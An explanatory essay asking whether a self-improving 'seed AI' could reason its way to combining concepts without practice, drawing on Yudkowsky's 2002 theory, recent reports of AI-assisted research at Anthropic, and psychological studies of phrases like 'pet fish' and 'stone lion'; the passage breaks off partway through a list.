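# Can a seed AI reason its way to combining concepts instead of learning it by practice?

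## What would it mean to skip the learning period?

Most English speakers understand the phrase "triangular light bulb" the first time they meet it, though hardly any of them have seen such an object. They know what "triangular" and "light bulb" mean, and they put the two together. Working out what two or more known concepts mean together is called concept combination. Adults do it all day without noticing, but the skill seems to rest on years of experience with shapes, glass and lamps, and with thousands of other pairs of adjective and noun. An AI able to examine and improve itself might reach the same skill by reasoning about how concepts ought to combine, instead of trying out many combinations and learning from the mistakes.

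The triangular light bulb comes from *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), a long paper on the design of a thinking machine by Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He asked readers to close their eyes and picture the bulb immediately, without conscious reasoning. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges, but said others might see a tetrahedron or a fluorescent tube bent into a triangle. He estimated that the process took less than a second, though it seemed to include turning a flat triangle into a solid shape, because light bulbs are solid, and smoothing the glass edges so they wouldn't cut anyone. This is one man's introspection, and he explicitly offered it as an illustration, not as evidence.

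Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, credit Yudkowsky with the term "seed AI". They define it as a general AI designed to understand itself and improve itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code, without human help. It may start out with very little intelligence.

The question arises for a seed AI in particular because people cannot observe how they combine concepts. They picture the bulb without seeing the steps that produced the picture. A seed AI could in principle read the code and data behind its own concepts, reason about what a good combining procedure would have to do, and write one. It would do this by deliberation, which is slow, explicit reasoning in a sequence of thoughts rather than an automatic response. The hope is that deliberation could replace the learning period, the experience and practice after which a learner combines concepts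 quickly and correctly.

"Skipping the learning period" can mean quite different things, because a child's learning period mixes several kinds of experience. Children experience the concepts themselves when they see lamps, handle glass or draw triangles. They practice combining concepts, as when a child hears "the square plate" and reaches for the wrong one. They also practice reasoning, through puzzles, arguments and later school, and most of that practice has nothing to do with plates or light bulbs. A machine might be able to skip one of these kinds of experience and still need the others.

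### Three versions of the claim

The strong version is that reasoning can replace all experience, including experience of the concepts. To confirm it, someone would have to build a system that correctly described a triangular light bulb without ever having received any data about lamps, glass or electricity, in pictures or in words.

A thought experiment is enough to refute the strong version of the claim, that a good reasoner can combine concepts without any experience of them. If two worlds differ only in whether people make light bulbs from brittle glass or soft rubber, a system with no information from either world will have the same thoughts in both. It will arrive at the same bulb and the same view on whether the edges need rounding, and in one world it will be wrong because it lacks a fact that it can't infer. A weaker version survives, in which a good reasoner needs some experience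 of each concept but much less than a child has.

According to the middle version, a learner that already has the concepts needs no practice at combining them. Suppose a system has learned about triangular things and light bulbs, but its makers have removed every adjective-noun phrase from its training. If it interprets its first hundred phrases as accurately as the last hundred of a million, the middle version holds for that system. The middle version is false for the system if it passes every test on the single concepts and has unlimited time to think, but fails on the early phrases and then improves with practice on other phrases.

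Much depends on what "having the concepts" includes. Yudkowsky says an AI that has the concept "triangle" but not "pyramid" is less likely to succeed in visualising the triangular bulb. He also guesses that his past use of the word "triangular" had already taught him that shape is what matters, so his mind never had to consider a triangle's colour or the thickness of its lines. One can count "pyramid" and the habit of attending to shape as parts of having the concept "triangular". The more one includes, the easier the middle version is to defend, but the less it promises, because the AI still has to practise while learning the concepts.

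The weak version claims that reasoning reduces the practice needed without removing it. Experimenters could test this on a given task with two copies of one system, one that must answer at once and one that may reason first. If the first needs 10,000 practice phrases to reach 90% correct and the second needs 200, the result confirms the weak version for that task. If both need 10,000, reasoning has not reduced the practice needed. The comparison is fair only if the experimenters also count the training that made the second copy a good reasoner. That could include a million earlier reasoning exercises, even if none of them mentioned the concepts being tested, although that training may be worthwhile if the same ability helps with many skills.

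### Some terms from machine learning

Most of the evidence on the middle and weak versions comes from neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training on examples means giving the network an input, comparing its output with the desired one, shifting every weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeating this many times. The resulting skill exists only in the values of the weights, and nobody writes it down as a rule.

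A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. If the model gave probability *p* to the word that came next, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. The average penalty is the model's loss. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes this loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text. He separates this first stage of training, pretraining, from a second stage of reinforcement learning.

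Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model makes an attempt, a person or a program scores it, and the training procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Kaplan explains that current models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things, during this stage. Reinforcement learning is the clearest machine counterpart of the practice that a seed AI would supposedly skip.

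The nearest counterpart of deliberation in a language model is chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning steps the model writes before its answer. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including its earlier steps, so later steps can build on earlier results. For the light bulb, the model might write that a triangle is flat but a bulb has to enclose a space, that a pyramid is a solid with triangular sides, and that glass edges cut, so they should be rounded off. A model that answers directly has to do all of this in the computation that produces its first words.

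Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of parts that the learner has met only separately or in other combinations. It is valuable because no learner can practise every combination. A thousand adjectives and a thousand nouns are only 2,000 words to learn, but they form a million pairs. In a more extreme example from Yudkowsky, a table listing the sum of every two 32-bit numbers would need eighteen billion billion entries, but a procedure that works on the digits needs no table.

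Researchers test for this ability with held-out combinations, which they keep out of training. Ten shapes and ten objects make 100 phrases. An experimenter might train a network on 80 of them, chosen so that every shape and every object appears several times, and test it on the other 20. A network that has only memorised its training phrases will do badly on those 20, however well it does on the 80. This test is easy to arrange with a small network and an artificial vocabulary. It is much harder with a language model trained on a large part of the public internet, because even an odd phrase may well be in the training data. "Triangular light bulb" has been in circulation since 2002, together with a description of the pyramid and its rounded edges, so a model's good answer to that phrase is very weak evidence that it can combine concepts.

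### Correct answers, speed and number of trials

Success at combining concepts can be measured by accuracy, speed, or the number of practice trials needed, and a system may do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose one system interprets 95 of 100 new phrases correctly with no practice at combining, but writes a page of reasoning for each. Another gets the same 95 right instantly, after practising on 50,000 phrases. Someone who wants to show that reasoning replaces practice will point to the first system, and someone who doubts it will reply that a person doesn't need a page of reasoning. Both are right, but they are using different measures. The human skill that prompted the question is accurate and fast, and the proposal is to reach it with few trials, so a full success would have to do well on all three measures.

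None of them is as simple to apply as it looks. Someone has to judge which answers are correct. For the triangular bulb, a pyramid, a tetrahedron and a bent tube are all acceptable, but a light bulb with a small triangle printed on it probably is not. Measuring speed in seconds can make a computer's response look automatic when it isn't, because a computer can run through a long chain of reasoning in the time a person takes to blink. The number of intermediate steps is a better measure of whether a response has become automatic.

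Trials are the hardest of the three to count. A language model that has never had a lesson in combining concepts has still had to predict "plate" after "square" and "box" after "wooden" during pretraining, and the training procedure corrected its weights each time. Whether that counts as experience of the concepts or as practice at combining them is partly a matter of definition. But a claim that a model learned "without any practice" covers its whole history, including pretraining, when nobody was trying to teach it this skill.

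### How close present systems come to a seed AI

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. The most detailed public estimate, from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, is that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL, adds that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did no measured part of it fully autonomously.

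According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology-news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). The 26% is the share at level 4, where AI "leads" by doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. That share was below 1% in February. Because Anthropic used its own product to rate that product, the steep rise is more informative than the exact figure.

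A seed AI would be at level 5 in every area and would set its own direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and states, "We are not there yet." The largest remaining gap it reports is in judging which goals to pursue. In one experiment, agents running on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

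METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers guessed the main reason was help from AI. The researchers also understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's staff described signs that this might come soon. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

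Present systems also differ from a seed AI in how they improve, and this difference matters more to the question of the learning period than the percentages do. A seed AI, as defined, rewrites its own code and is better from then on. Claude helps write the code and run the experiments that lead to a new model, but that model still gets its abilities from pretraining and reinforcement learning. The research itself also relies heavily on trial and error. In a test that Anthropic repeats with each release, Claude has to make a small model's training code run faster, which it does by repeatedly rewriting, running and timing the code. Between May 2025 and April 2026, the average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

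## What did the original seed AI proposal say about reasoning and concepts?

Yudkowsky developed his theory of concepts during several years of work on how to build a seed AI. In 2000 he announced a long document on the subject in a mailing-list post, *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*. A list of development milestones followed in 2001, and the draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* in 2002. The book containing *Levels* was not published until 2007.

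Most of this work is about general intelligence, and little of it is about self-improvement. In another post, *Re: AI:This is how we do it* (2002), Yudkowsky guessed that building general intelligence would take 80% of the effort of making a seed AI, with 10% for making it improve itself and 10% for making it friendly to people. An AI has to be fairly intelligent before it can usefully redesign itself, so the question of where its first concepts come from arises long before it can reason about how to combine them.

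### Five levels, with reasoning at the top

Yudkowsky called his theory deliberative general intelligence. It divides a mind into five levels, each of which depends on the one below.

| Level | What it consists of | In the light bulb example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberation | Sequences of thoughts that solve a problem | Working out how to manufacture such a bulb |
| Thoughts | One-time structures built from concepts | "Triangular light bulb" |
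| Concepts | Reusable patterns learned from experience | "Triangular" and "light bulb" |
| Sensory modalities | Sight, hearing and other senses, or artificial counterparts | Detecting edges and surfaces in a real or imagined bulb |
| Code | Programs and data structures (in people, neurons) | The operations that store and change an image |

Programmers write the code and can build the sensory modalities directly, but the AI has to learn its concepts, and it invents its thoughts as it goes along. This makes it hard to replace experience with reasoning. Deliberation consists of thoughts, thoughts consist of concepts, and concepts come from experience, so an AI with no experience would have nothing to reason with.

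Each concept has a kernel, a stored pattern with two uses. The kernel of "red" lets a mind recognise a red object, and it also lets the mind take an imagined yellow lemon and turn it red. Yudkowsky sets three demands that a design for kernels has to meet at the same time:

- A kernel has to work in both directions, recognising things and altering mental images.
- It needs enough internal structure for combinations such as "triangular light bulb", in which only one aspect of a concept applies.
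- A computer has to be able to form new kernels from sensory experience with a feasible amount of computation.

The red lemon example shows why the demands are harder to meet together than apart. Training a neural network to detect red is easy, given examples of red and non-red things. If a second network were then trained to make things red, with the detector's output as its score, a flat, bright red patch in the outline of a lemon would probably score higher than a realistic red lemon with shading and texture.

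The problem can be solved for simple concepts. Suppose an AI plays a game in which the objects that open a lock all happen to be red. Their colours form a tight cluster compared with the colours of all the objects in the game. The AI can store the cluster's centre and spread as a kernel. To recognise red, it measures how far a new colour lies from the centre, relative to the spread. To imagine something red, it loads the central colour into the part of its visual system that controls colour.

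This method can't represent anything that depends on two features together, and Yudkowsky gives no kernel for "triangular" or "light bulb". He admits that his account describes the mind but doesn't explain how to build one. A seed AI that tried to reason out a procedure for combining concepts would therefore have to invent something the theory doesn't specify.

### The triangular light bulb, step by step

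Yudkowsky considers "triangular light bulb" a harder combination than "green light bulb" or "triangular parking lot". He reconstructs how he came to picture a glass pyramid, although he noticed only parts of the process.

He had to choose which aspect of "triangular" to apply to the bulb, and he chose shape without noticing. He attributes this to his past use of the word, and also guesses that he first formed the concept from things that shared a shape but not a colour.

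Applying the shape caused a conflict, because a triangle is flat and a light bulb is solid. He was briefly aware of the conflict, but not of how his mind detected it. The conflict disappeared when the triangle became a pyramid. He suggests that his mind tried out several concepts related to "triangle" at once and kept the one that fitted best, but he could not rule out that it went directly from triangle to pyramid or used a more creative process.

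The pyramid now had sharp edges and was still made of glass, a material that came from "light bulb". Like most people, he had learned from his parents' warnings and later experience that sharp glass is dangerous. He argues that reacting to it takes no chain of reasoning, because the perceptual system that spots real broken glass can also react to an imagined piece. The edges then became round, which required his mind to have an adjustable quantity that runs from sharp to rounded. He calls this a "knob", following the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Inventing the knob on the spot would have been much more creative than picking one from a stock of knobs.

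Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second. If the whole process took less than a second, as he estimates, it took fewer than 200 sequential steps, however many neurons were working in parallel. This is the firmest part of the account because it depends more on biology and a rough timing than on introspection. People are therefore very unlikely to combine familiar concepts by long explicit reasoning, though this doesn't explain how they acquired the ability.

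The proposed mechanism is more speculative. Yudkowsky thinks the mind builds an image from the top down, starting with general features such as overall shape and checking for conflicts before it fills in finer detail. The visual system would then have to run in reverse as well, with "feature controllers" that produce edges and surfaces in addition to the detectors that find them. In support, he cites an estimate that in cats, about ten times as many nerve fibres run from the visual cortex back to the relay station that feeds it as run in the forward direction. He acknowledges that the neuroscience of the time allowed for feature controllers, but that neuroscientists did not claim they exist.

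Experience contributed to every step of his reconstruction. He had learned from it which aspect of "triangular" matters, that "pyramid" was an alternative, and that glass cuts. An AI that had all this knowledge in explicit form could probably reach the same pyramid by slow reasoning, but it would still have to get the knowledge from somewhere.

### What reasoning could take over

The case for reasoning comes from the last part of the paper, where Yudkowsky lists advantages that artificial minds might have over human ones. One is that an AI could use deliberation in processes that are automatic in people, such as forming concept kernels. A person who learns the concept "red" has no control over the pattern that the brain stores. A seed AI might examine a candidate pattern, work out that it would fail for objects in shadow, and correct it before encountering one. He thinks it would be unhealthy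 for programmers to be permanently involved in adjusting an AI's kernels, but he doesn't object to the AI adjusting them through its own deliberation once it is advanced enough.

An AI must be able to observe its kernels to reason about them. People can think about their own thoughts, but they can't inspect their concept kernels, the way they allocate attention, or the process that strengthens a skill. An AI with access to these could notice regularities in them and act on what it found. Yudkowsky would also give the AI a sensory modality for code, so that it would perceive two differently written versions of an algorithm as the same thing, much as people recognize a chess pawn after someone tilts it. An AI with this sense might understand its own combining procedure better than its programmers did.

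Speed is another advantage. A computer chip in 2002 performed about two billion steps a second, ten million times the rate of a neuron, so simple and routine reasoning could run far faster than in a person. The chip had no advantage in work that the brain does in parallel. It would have needed about 14 hours to simulate one update of each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, at one synapse per step.

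Yudkowsky therefore considers redesigning some mental processes, such as memory, to suit computers. People may recall a relevant fact by comparing the present situation with a huge number of memories at once. An AI without the parallel hardware to do this might search only a small part of its memory and miss connections that are obvious to a person, but it could perhaps compensate with longer chains of reasoning. Here reasoning does replace an automatic human ability, but the AI still needs memories to search.

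### Why ready-made concepts fall short

Yudkowsky is much more sceptical about giving an AI concepts that it has not learned. He doubts that a programmer could write a good concept of "butterfly" by hand. People who learn to recognise butterflies also remember particular butterflies and connect the concept with related ones such as "fluttering". The resulting pattern combines easily with "blue" to produce an image of a blue butterfly. He expects a hand-written concept to lack this richness.

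He describes two faults that ready-made concepts tend to have. Opacity means that the AI's own processes can't modify the concept, because it came from outside in a form they can't work with. Isolation means that the AI lacks what it would have learned on the way to the concept, including simpler concepts that lead up to it and similar ones it would have met at about the same time. Isolation is why the AI that has "triangle" but not "pyramid" has trouble with the light bulb.

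A concept that a seed AI built for itself by reasoning would probably avoid opacity, since Yudkowsky's remedy for opacity is for the AI to create its own content. Isolation is harder to avoid. An AI that reasoned its way directly to "pyramid", without any experience of solid objects, might still lack "cone" and "prism" and fail on the next phrase. It could try to work out the neighbouring concepts too, but Yudkowsky considers the same remedy for programmers, who might supply many related pieces of knowledge at once, and concludes that it would be no substitute for learning them naturally. A seed AI might do this better than programmers, but he doesn't argue that it would.

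He also thinks an AI should learn how concepts relate mainly by using them and seeing which things they both apply to. Through introspection, it could compare two kernels directly and discover that the colours it calls burgundy all fall within red. He thinks this might help now and then but should not replace experience with the concepts. He doesn't explicitly extend this point to combining concepts.

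Yudkowsky argues that "pure" abstract reasoning has caused failures in AI and "should be considered harmful". He accepts that people can reason without picturing anything. For example, someone who believes that all penguins are green can conclude that a red object costing $1,000 is not a penguin. But they know that red excludes green because they have seen both colours, and abstract reasoning often uses metaphors drawn from the senses. He expects that an early AI may have to visualise in full what a person could reason about abstractly. These points count against the strong version of the claim, in which reasoning replaces even experience of the concepts, but not against the version in which an AI has plenty of sensory experience and lacks only practice at combining concepts.

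### How an AI would learn "five"

A long worked example shows how much experience Yudkowsky's design requires. In it, an AI works with strings of letters and has no built-in ability to count. It has to discover that "hcfrb", "yhumd", "exbvb" and "gxqrc" each have five letters, while "qiqa" and "ndaxfw" do not. The AI can't discover this by paying attention only to number, because number is not one of the features it perceives.

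Once the AI has the concept of five, it can apply it by recalling a group of five things and pairing each item in the new group with a different item in the remembered one. If no item in either group is left over, the new group has five members.

A programmer could instead write a much faster routine that counts objects directly. It would count only what the programmer had planned for, perhaps billiard balls but not groups of balls or the AI's own thoughts. The AI can also change individual parts of the matching procedure, much as EURISKO, an earlier program, modified its own rules of thumb. If the AI allows unpaired items in the remembered group, the concept becomes "five or fewer". If it requires unpaired items in the new group, the concept becomes "more than five".

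The AI would reach this procedure through a series of simpler concepts, practicing each one on exercises that Yudkowsky calls microtasks. It learns that objects do not appear or vanish by themselves, that one peg can't fill two holes, and that a pairing may be complete or leave something over. It combines these into one-to-one matching, and only then meets a task that it can solve by forming the concept "five". If it tried to learn the whole procedure at once and then got a group wrong, it might not be able to tell which part was at fault.

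In one exercise, the AI gets nine pegs and nine holes, with the holes divided into groups of four, three and two. It has to divide the pegs among three rooms, one for each group, before it may put any into holes. It doesn't find out whether it divided them correctly until afterwards.

A simpler exercise is a series of gates. At each gate the AI sees several options, chooses one according to its current guess at the rule, and learns whether the choice was right. If the concept is "five", the right option always contains five billiard balls, whatever their size, position or movement. The AI completes the exercise when it passes ten gates in a row at the first try. Even with only two options at each gate, guessing would achieve this about once in 1,024 attempts. The programmers have to supply a very large number of variations so that the AI can't memorise the answers.

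Even then, the AI may learn the wrong rule. If each ball takes about the same time to process, the AI could pass every gate by picking the group that takes about 20 milliseconds to process. Yudkowsky mentions a similar mistake in research on infants. Infants in one experiment were responding to the length of the objects' outlines, though the experiment had seemed to show that they could tell small numbers of objects apart.

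This is trial and error, but reasoning makes it more efficient because the AI forms a hypothesis about the rule and tests it. If all six concepts in the series used the ten-gate format, an AI that never made a mistake would need only 60 trials. A real learner would need more because it starts without knowing the rules, but Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how many. His design requires many kinds of experience in the right order, but not necessarily much repetition.

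Another reason he gives for the exercises is that an AI may have a concept without knowing when it is useful, so it also needs the experience of discovering the concept and solving a problem with it. In his words, "one learns to use concepts by using them". This is his clearest statement against the middle version, in which an AI that has the concepts needs no practice at combining them. It is weak evidence, though, because he offers no experiment, and "five" is an example of learning a new concept, not of combining two familiar ones.

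An earlier plan relied more on ready-made concepts. *Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a message to the SL4 mailing list, proposed that programmers first write a symbol for "three billiard balls" by hand, then work up to descriptions such as "three sets of four billiard balls". Later they would delete the symbol for "three" and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept was obviously useful, so that it had to recreate the concept for itself.

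The early stage of this plan is close to the middle version, since the AI combines concepts without having practised. But the programmers do the practising for it. They build a general mechanism and then, as Yudkowsky puts it, "sweat for a while" to make it work in a particular case.

### Which version of the claim the text supports

Yudkowsky rejects the strong version. He argues that an AI can't learn a concept without experiences to abstract it from, though those experiences can be simulated. He does not assert the middle version, and his remarks on isolation and on learning by use count against it. The weak version, in which reasoning reduces the need for practice without removing it, fits the text best. An advanced AI could use reasoning to improve its concepts and make up for weaknesses in its automatic processes, but it would still learn from experience. This is only a suggestion about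 what artificial minds might do, and he had built no program to test it.

Neither the 2002 paper nor the milestones message proposes that a seed AI could skip the learning period. That idea is an extrapolation from the passages about concept kernels and introspection. It also fits badly with the order of development Yudkowsky expected, in which a young seed AI would reason poorly and could improve only small parts of itself, using simple measures of success that its programmers supplied. By the time it could redesign how its concepts combine, it would already have done a great many exercises.

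Yudkowsky expects that advanced AIs could share memories and skills directly, in the form their minds store them. A second AI might then skip the learning period by copying a whole network of concepts, along with the skill of combining them. But it would be relying on what another AI had learned from experience, not on reasoning.

Yudkowsky later criticized the theory. In his autobiographical essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he recalls that in 2002 he believed he was writing about AI and was opposed to human-like designs, but was "still looking to the human brain for inspiration". He now says the paper was about the evolutionary psychology of human intelligence. This criticism weakens the paper's objections to skipping practice, though it doesn't refute any particular claim about concepts. If the five levels mainly describe how evolution happened to build people, the need to learn concepts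 by using them may apply to people but not to every possible machine.

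## What has to be worked out when two concepts are combined?

Since about 1980, psychologists, linguists and philosophers have tried to describe how people combine concepts, the step that Yudkowsky's theory leaves open. None of their accounts covers every phrase, but together they give a fair idea of what a mind has to know to combine two concepts, and how much of that it could work out by reasoning.

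### Red apples, small elephants and stone lions

The simplest rule is that a phrase applies to whatever both of its words apply to. *A probabilistic framework for analysing the compositionality of conceptual combinations* (2013) gives the example of "black cat", whose meaning is the overlap between black objects and cats. Someone who can recognise black things and cats needs no practice to apply this rule, and it works just as well for thousands of other pairs.

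A simple rule for combining an adjective with a noun is to pick out the things that both words describe. This works for "red apple", since a red apple is also a red fruit. It fails for "small elephant", because "small" here means small for an elephant, and a small elephant is not a small animal. A good reasoner could correct the rule by making size relative to the noun, but it would still have to know how big elephants usually are.

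A fake gun is not a gun, so a listener who combines "fake" with "gun" has to keep some properties of guns, such as the shape, and drop others, such as the ability to fire. Which ones to drop depends on the noun. A passport may have the right paper and stamps and a true photograph of its owner, and still be fake because no government issued it. The listener therefore has to know what makes each kind of thing genuine.

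The effect of an adjective like "stone" depends on the noun. A stone wall is a wall, but a stone lion is a statue. The grammar doesn't mark this difference, but listeners work it out because they know that builders use stone for walls and that no living animal is made of it.

### The pet fish problem

Sometimes the simple rule correctly picks out the members of a category but gives the wrong idea of a typical member. A guppy is a pet fish because it is both a pet and a fish. It is a poor example of a pet compared with a dog, and a poor example of a fish compared with a salmon, but it is an excellent example of a pet fish.

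In 1981, the psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith used this problem to attack fuzzy set theory, a mathematical treatment of vague categories. *Conjunctions of Social Categories Considered from Different Points of View* (Hampton, Dillane and colleagues, 2010) recounts the dispute. In the theory, a thing belongs to a category to some degree between 0 and 1. Lotfi Zadeh, who invented it, proposed combining categories by either taking the smaller of the two degrees or multiplying them. If a guppy scores 0.7 as a pet and 0.8 as a fish, it scores 0.7 as a pet fish by the first rule and 0.56 by the second. Neither rule can give a combination a higher score than either part, but people rate the guppy higher as a pet fish than as a pet or as a fish.

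In 1982 Osherson and Smith proved that no function of the two typicality scores gives the right result for all pairs of concepts. Such a function must give the same result whenever the two scores are the same, even if the concepts are different. The scores don't include the information that pets live in houses and fish live in water. Later theories therefore combine the contents of the concepts instead of the scores.

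### Changing one attribute

*Combining Prototypes* (Smith, Osherson and colleagues, 1988) presents the most precise of these theories. Here, a prototype is a stored description of the usual properties of a concept's examples. The prototype of "apple" has attributes such as colour, shape and texture. Each attribute has a number of votes, divided among its possible values, and a weight called diagnosticity, which measures how useful the attribute is for telling apples from other things.

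In the worked example, "apple" has 25 votes for red and 5 for green, and the weights are 1 for colour, 0.5 for shape and 0.25 for texture. Each attribute's score is the number of votes that the object and the prototype share, minus the votes that only one of them has, all multiplied by the attribute's weight. The sum of these scores measures how typical the object is. A red apple has 30 votes for red and shares 25 of them with the prototype. This leaves 5 unmatched red votes for the apple and 5 unmatched green votes for the prototype, so colour contributes 25 − 5 − 5 = 15. Shape adds 2.5 and texture 3.75, for a total of 21.25. A brown apple of the same shape and texture shares no colour votes with the prototype, so its colour contributes 0 − 30 − 30 = −60 and its total is −53.75.

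The adjective "red" then selects the noun's colour attribute, moves all 30 colour votes to red, and raises the weight of colour, which Smith and his coauthors doubled for the example. "Brown" works the same way but moves the votes to brown.

| Object | Score as "apple" | Score as "red apple" | Score as "brown apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red apple | 21.25 | 66.25 | −113.75 |
| A brown apple | −53.75 | −113.75 | 66.25 |

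These scores follow the pattern of people's judgements. People find a red apple more typical of "red apple" than of "apple". The difference is larger between a brown apple's typicality as a "brown apple" and as an "apple" (120 points against 45 in these scores), because brown is an unusual colour for an apple.

To test the model on real concepts, the researchers had 60 students list properties of fruits and vegetables, and turned the lists into votes. Another 30 students rated how typical different fruits and vegetables were of phrases such as "red fruit" and "long vegetable". The average correlation between the model's predictions and the ratings was about 0.70, and for the four vegetable phrases it was 0.88. The model did badly on "white fruit" and "long fruit", which the researchers attributed to having chosen hardly any white or long fruits. They had also adjusted the model's four free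 parameters to fit these same ratings, so the correlations are probably somewhat inflated.

This model supports the middle version of the claim, that a learner which already has the concepts needs no practice at combining them. The learner needs experience to set the votes and weights, but the procedure can then handle "striped apple" the first time it comes up. A reasoner might even work out why the weight of colour should rise. Smith and his coauthors suggest that we compare an apple with oranges but a red apple with green ones, which differ from it only in colour. The best fit to the students' ratings multiplied the weight by about 8.4 for vegetables and 4.2 for fruit, and it is hard to see how anyone could have deduced those numbers without asking people.

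The model's weakness is that an adjective changes only the attribute it names. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, found that people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones. "Wooden" apparently changes the size as well as the material. Smith and colleagues replied that this may have little to do with combining concepts, since people have seen wooden spoons and may remember how big they are. This fair objection applies to many experiments with familiar phrases. But an AI that had never encountered a wooden spoon couldn't rely on memory. It would have to reason that wood is weaker than steel and that cooks stir deep pots with wooden spoons, and neither fact is likely to be in its prototype of "spoon".

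For the triangular light bulb, selective modification would only move all the bulb's shape votes to "triangular". It wouldn't turn the flat triangle into a pyramid or round off the edges.

### What a pet fish inherits

When two nouns describe the same thing, as in "pet fish", each has its own full set of attributes. The psychologist James Hampton proposed that people first combine both sets into one list, in which an attribute's importance is the average of its importance for the two concepts. Some of these attributes conflict, since pets are warm and cuddly and fish are cold and slippery. People then remove the contradictions by keeping any attribute that is necessary for one of the concepts and dropping any that one of the concepts makes impossible.

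Logic alone can show that nothing is both warm and cold, but not whether a pet fish is warm or cold. Deciding that requires knowing that a pet can be cold but a fish can't be warm and cuddly. Hampton and colleagues accept that experience with real objects and background theories of the world may both contribute to this decision.

The model explains how a pet fish comes to be cold, but not why a guppy is such a good one. Costello's (2000) explanation, in *An Exemplar Model of Classification in Single and Combined Categories*, depends on what the guppy is compared with. He imagines a memory of only ten animals: two lobsters, four fish, three dogs and a terrapin, with the dogs and the terrapin labelled as pets. He measures how strongly an attribute points to a category by dividing the number of members that have it by the total number of members plus the non-members that have it. Two of the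 four fish (the goldfish and the guppy) live in a house, but so do the four animals labelled as pets, so living in a house is weak evidence of being a fish (2 / (4 + 4) = 0.25). In the phrase "pet fish", the comparison is only with animals that are neither pets nor fish. These are the lobsters, and neither lives in a house, so the figure rises to 2 / 4 = 0.5.

When Costello adds up the evidence from all the attributes, the goldfish scores higher as a pet fish (0.89) than as a pet (0.71) or a fish (0.81). The spaniel doesn't show this effect, scoring 0.96 as a pet, 0.98 as a dog and 0.95 as a pet dog. This fits Hampton's earlier finding that the effect is less likely when the two categories have many members in common. Ten invented records can't show that people combine concepts this way, but they do show that the pet fish problem can be solved without practice with the phrase. Costello points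 out that the same sums work for "pet lobster", even though the memory holds no example of one, and an animal with claws that lives in a house would be a good example.

### Nouns that could go together in several ways

A pair of nouns often doesn't specify how the two things are connected. A robin snake might be a snake that eats robins or a snake with a red breast. The psychologist Edward Wisniewski called the first kind a relation reading, in which the two things stay separate and something links them, and the second a property reading, in which one thing has a feature of the other. *Polysemy in Conceptual Combination* (Costello and Keane, 1997) reports that each kind typically made up 30–50% of the answers in studies by Wisniewski and colleagues. One theory is that people find property readings by lining up the two concepts and looking for differences. Elephants and birds both have a size,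 but the sizes differ, so an elephant bird is a big bird.

For relation readings, Gagné and Shoben (1997) argue in *Influence of Thematic Relations on the Comprehension of Modifier-Noun Combinations* that one has to supply the missing relation between the nouns, as when "mountain stream" means a stream in the mountains. They propose that people know how often each noun has gone with each relation in phrases they have met. "Mountain" usually tells us where something is, so "mountain stream" is easier to understand than "mountain magazine", a magazine about mountains. In their experiments, ease of understanding depended on past uses of the first noun but not of the second. Later experiments by other researchers found that the second noun matters too, and that the first noun's effect depends on the general kind of thing the second names.

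Of these accounts, this one challenges the middle version most. The frequencies come from earlier combinations, so an AI could know everything about mountains and streams and still not know the frequencies. But the experiments measured how easily people interpret combinations, and an AI with time to think could go through the possible relations one by one. If the patterns depend on the general kinds of things being combined, as the later experiments suggest, it might also derive many of them from the concepts. For example, mountains are places, and streams are found in places. The evidence therefore explains why practice makes people quick better than it shows that practice is necessary to get the right answer.

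A combined phrase often has no single right meaning. Costello and Keane asked students in Dublin what 24 new phrases could plausibly mean, and analysed 1,019 interpretations. "Bed pencil" could be a pencil kept beside the bed for writing messages, a bed-shaped pencil, a very thin bed, or a pencil case. Of all the interpretations, 46% were relations between the two things (the pencil beside the bed), 33% were properties of one applied to the other (the bed-shaped pencil), and 15% were things that already exist (the pencil case). The students gave about two interpretations per phrase, and slightly more when the second noun was an artefact, probably because artefacts have uses. An elephant gun, for example, could be for shooting elephants or, less plausibly, for elephants to shoot with.

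Costello and Keane suggest that people choose among such readings by applying three constraints:

- **Diagnosticity** (which they call inclusion in this paper). A good reading uses features that set each concept apart. A cactus fish is better as a prickly fish than as a green one, because plenty of other plants are green.
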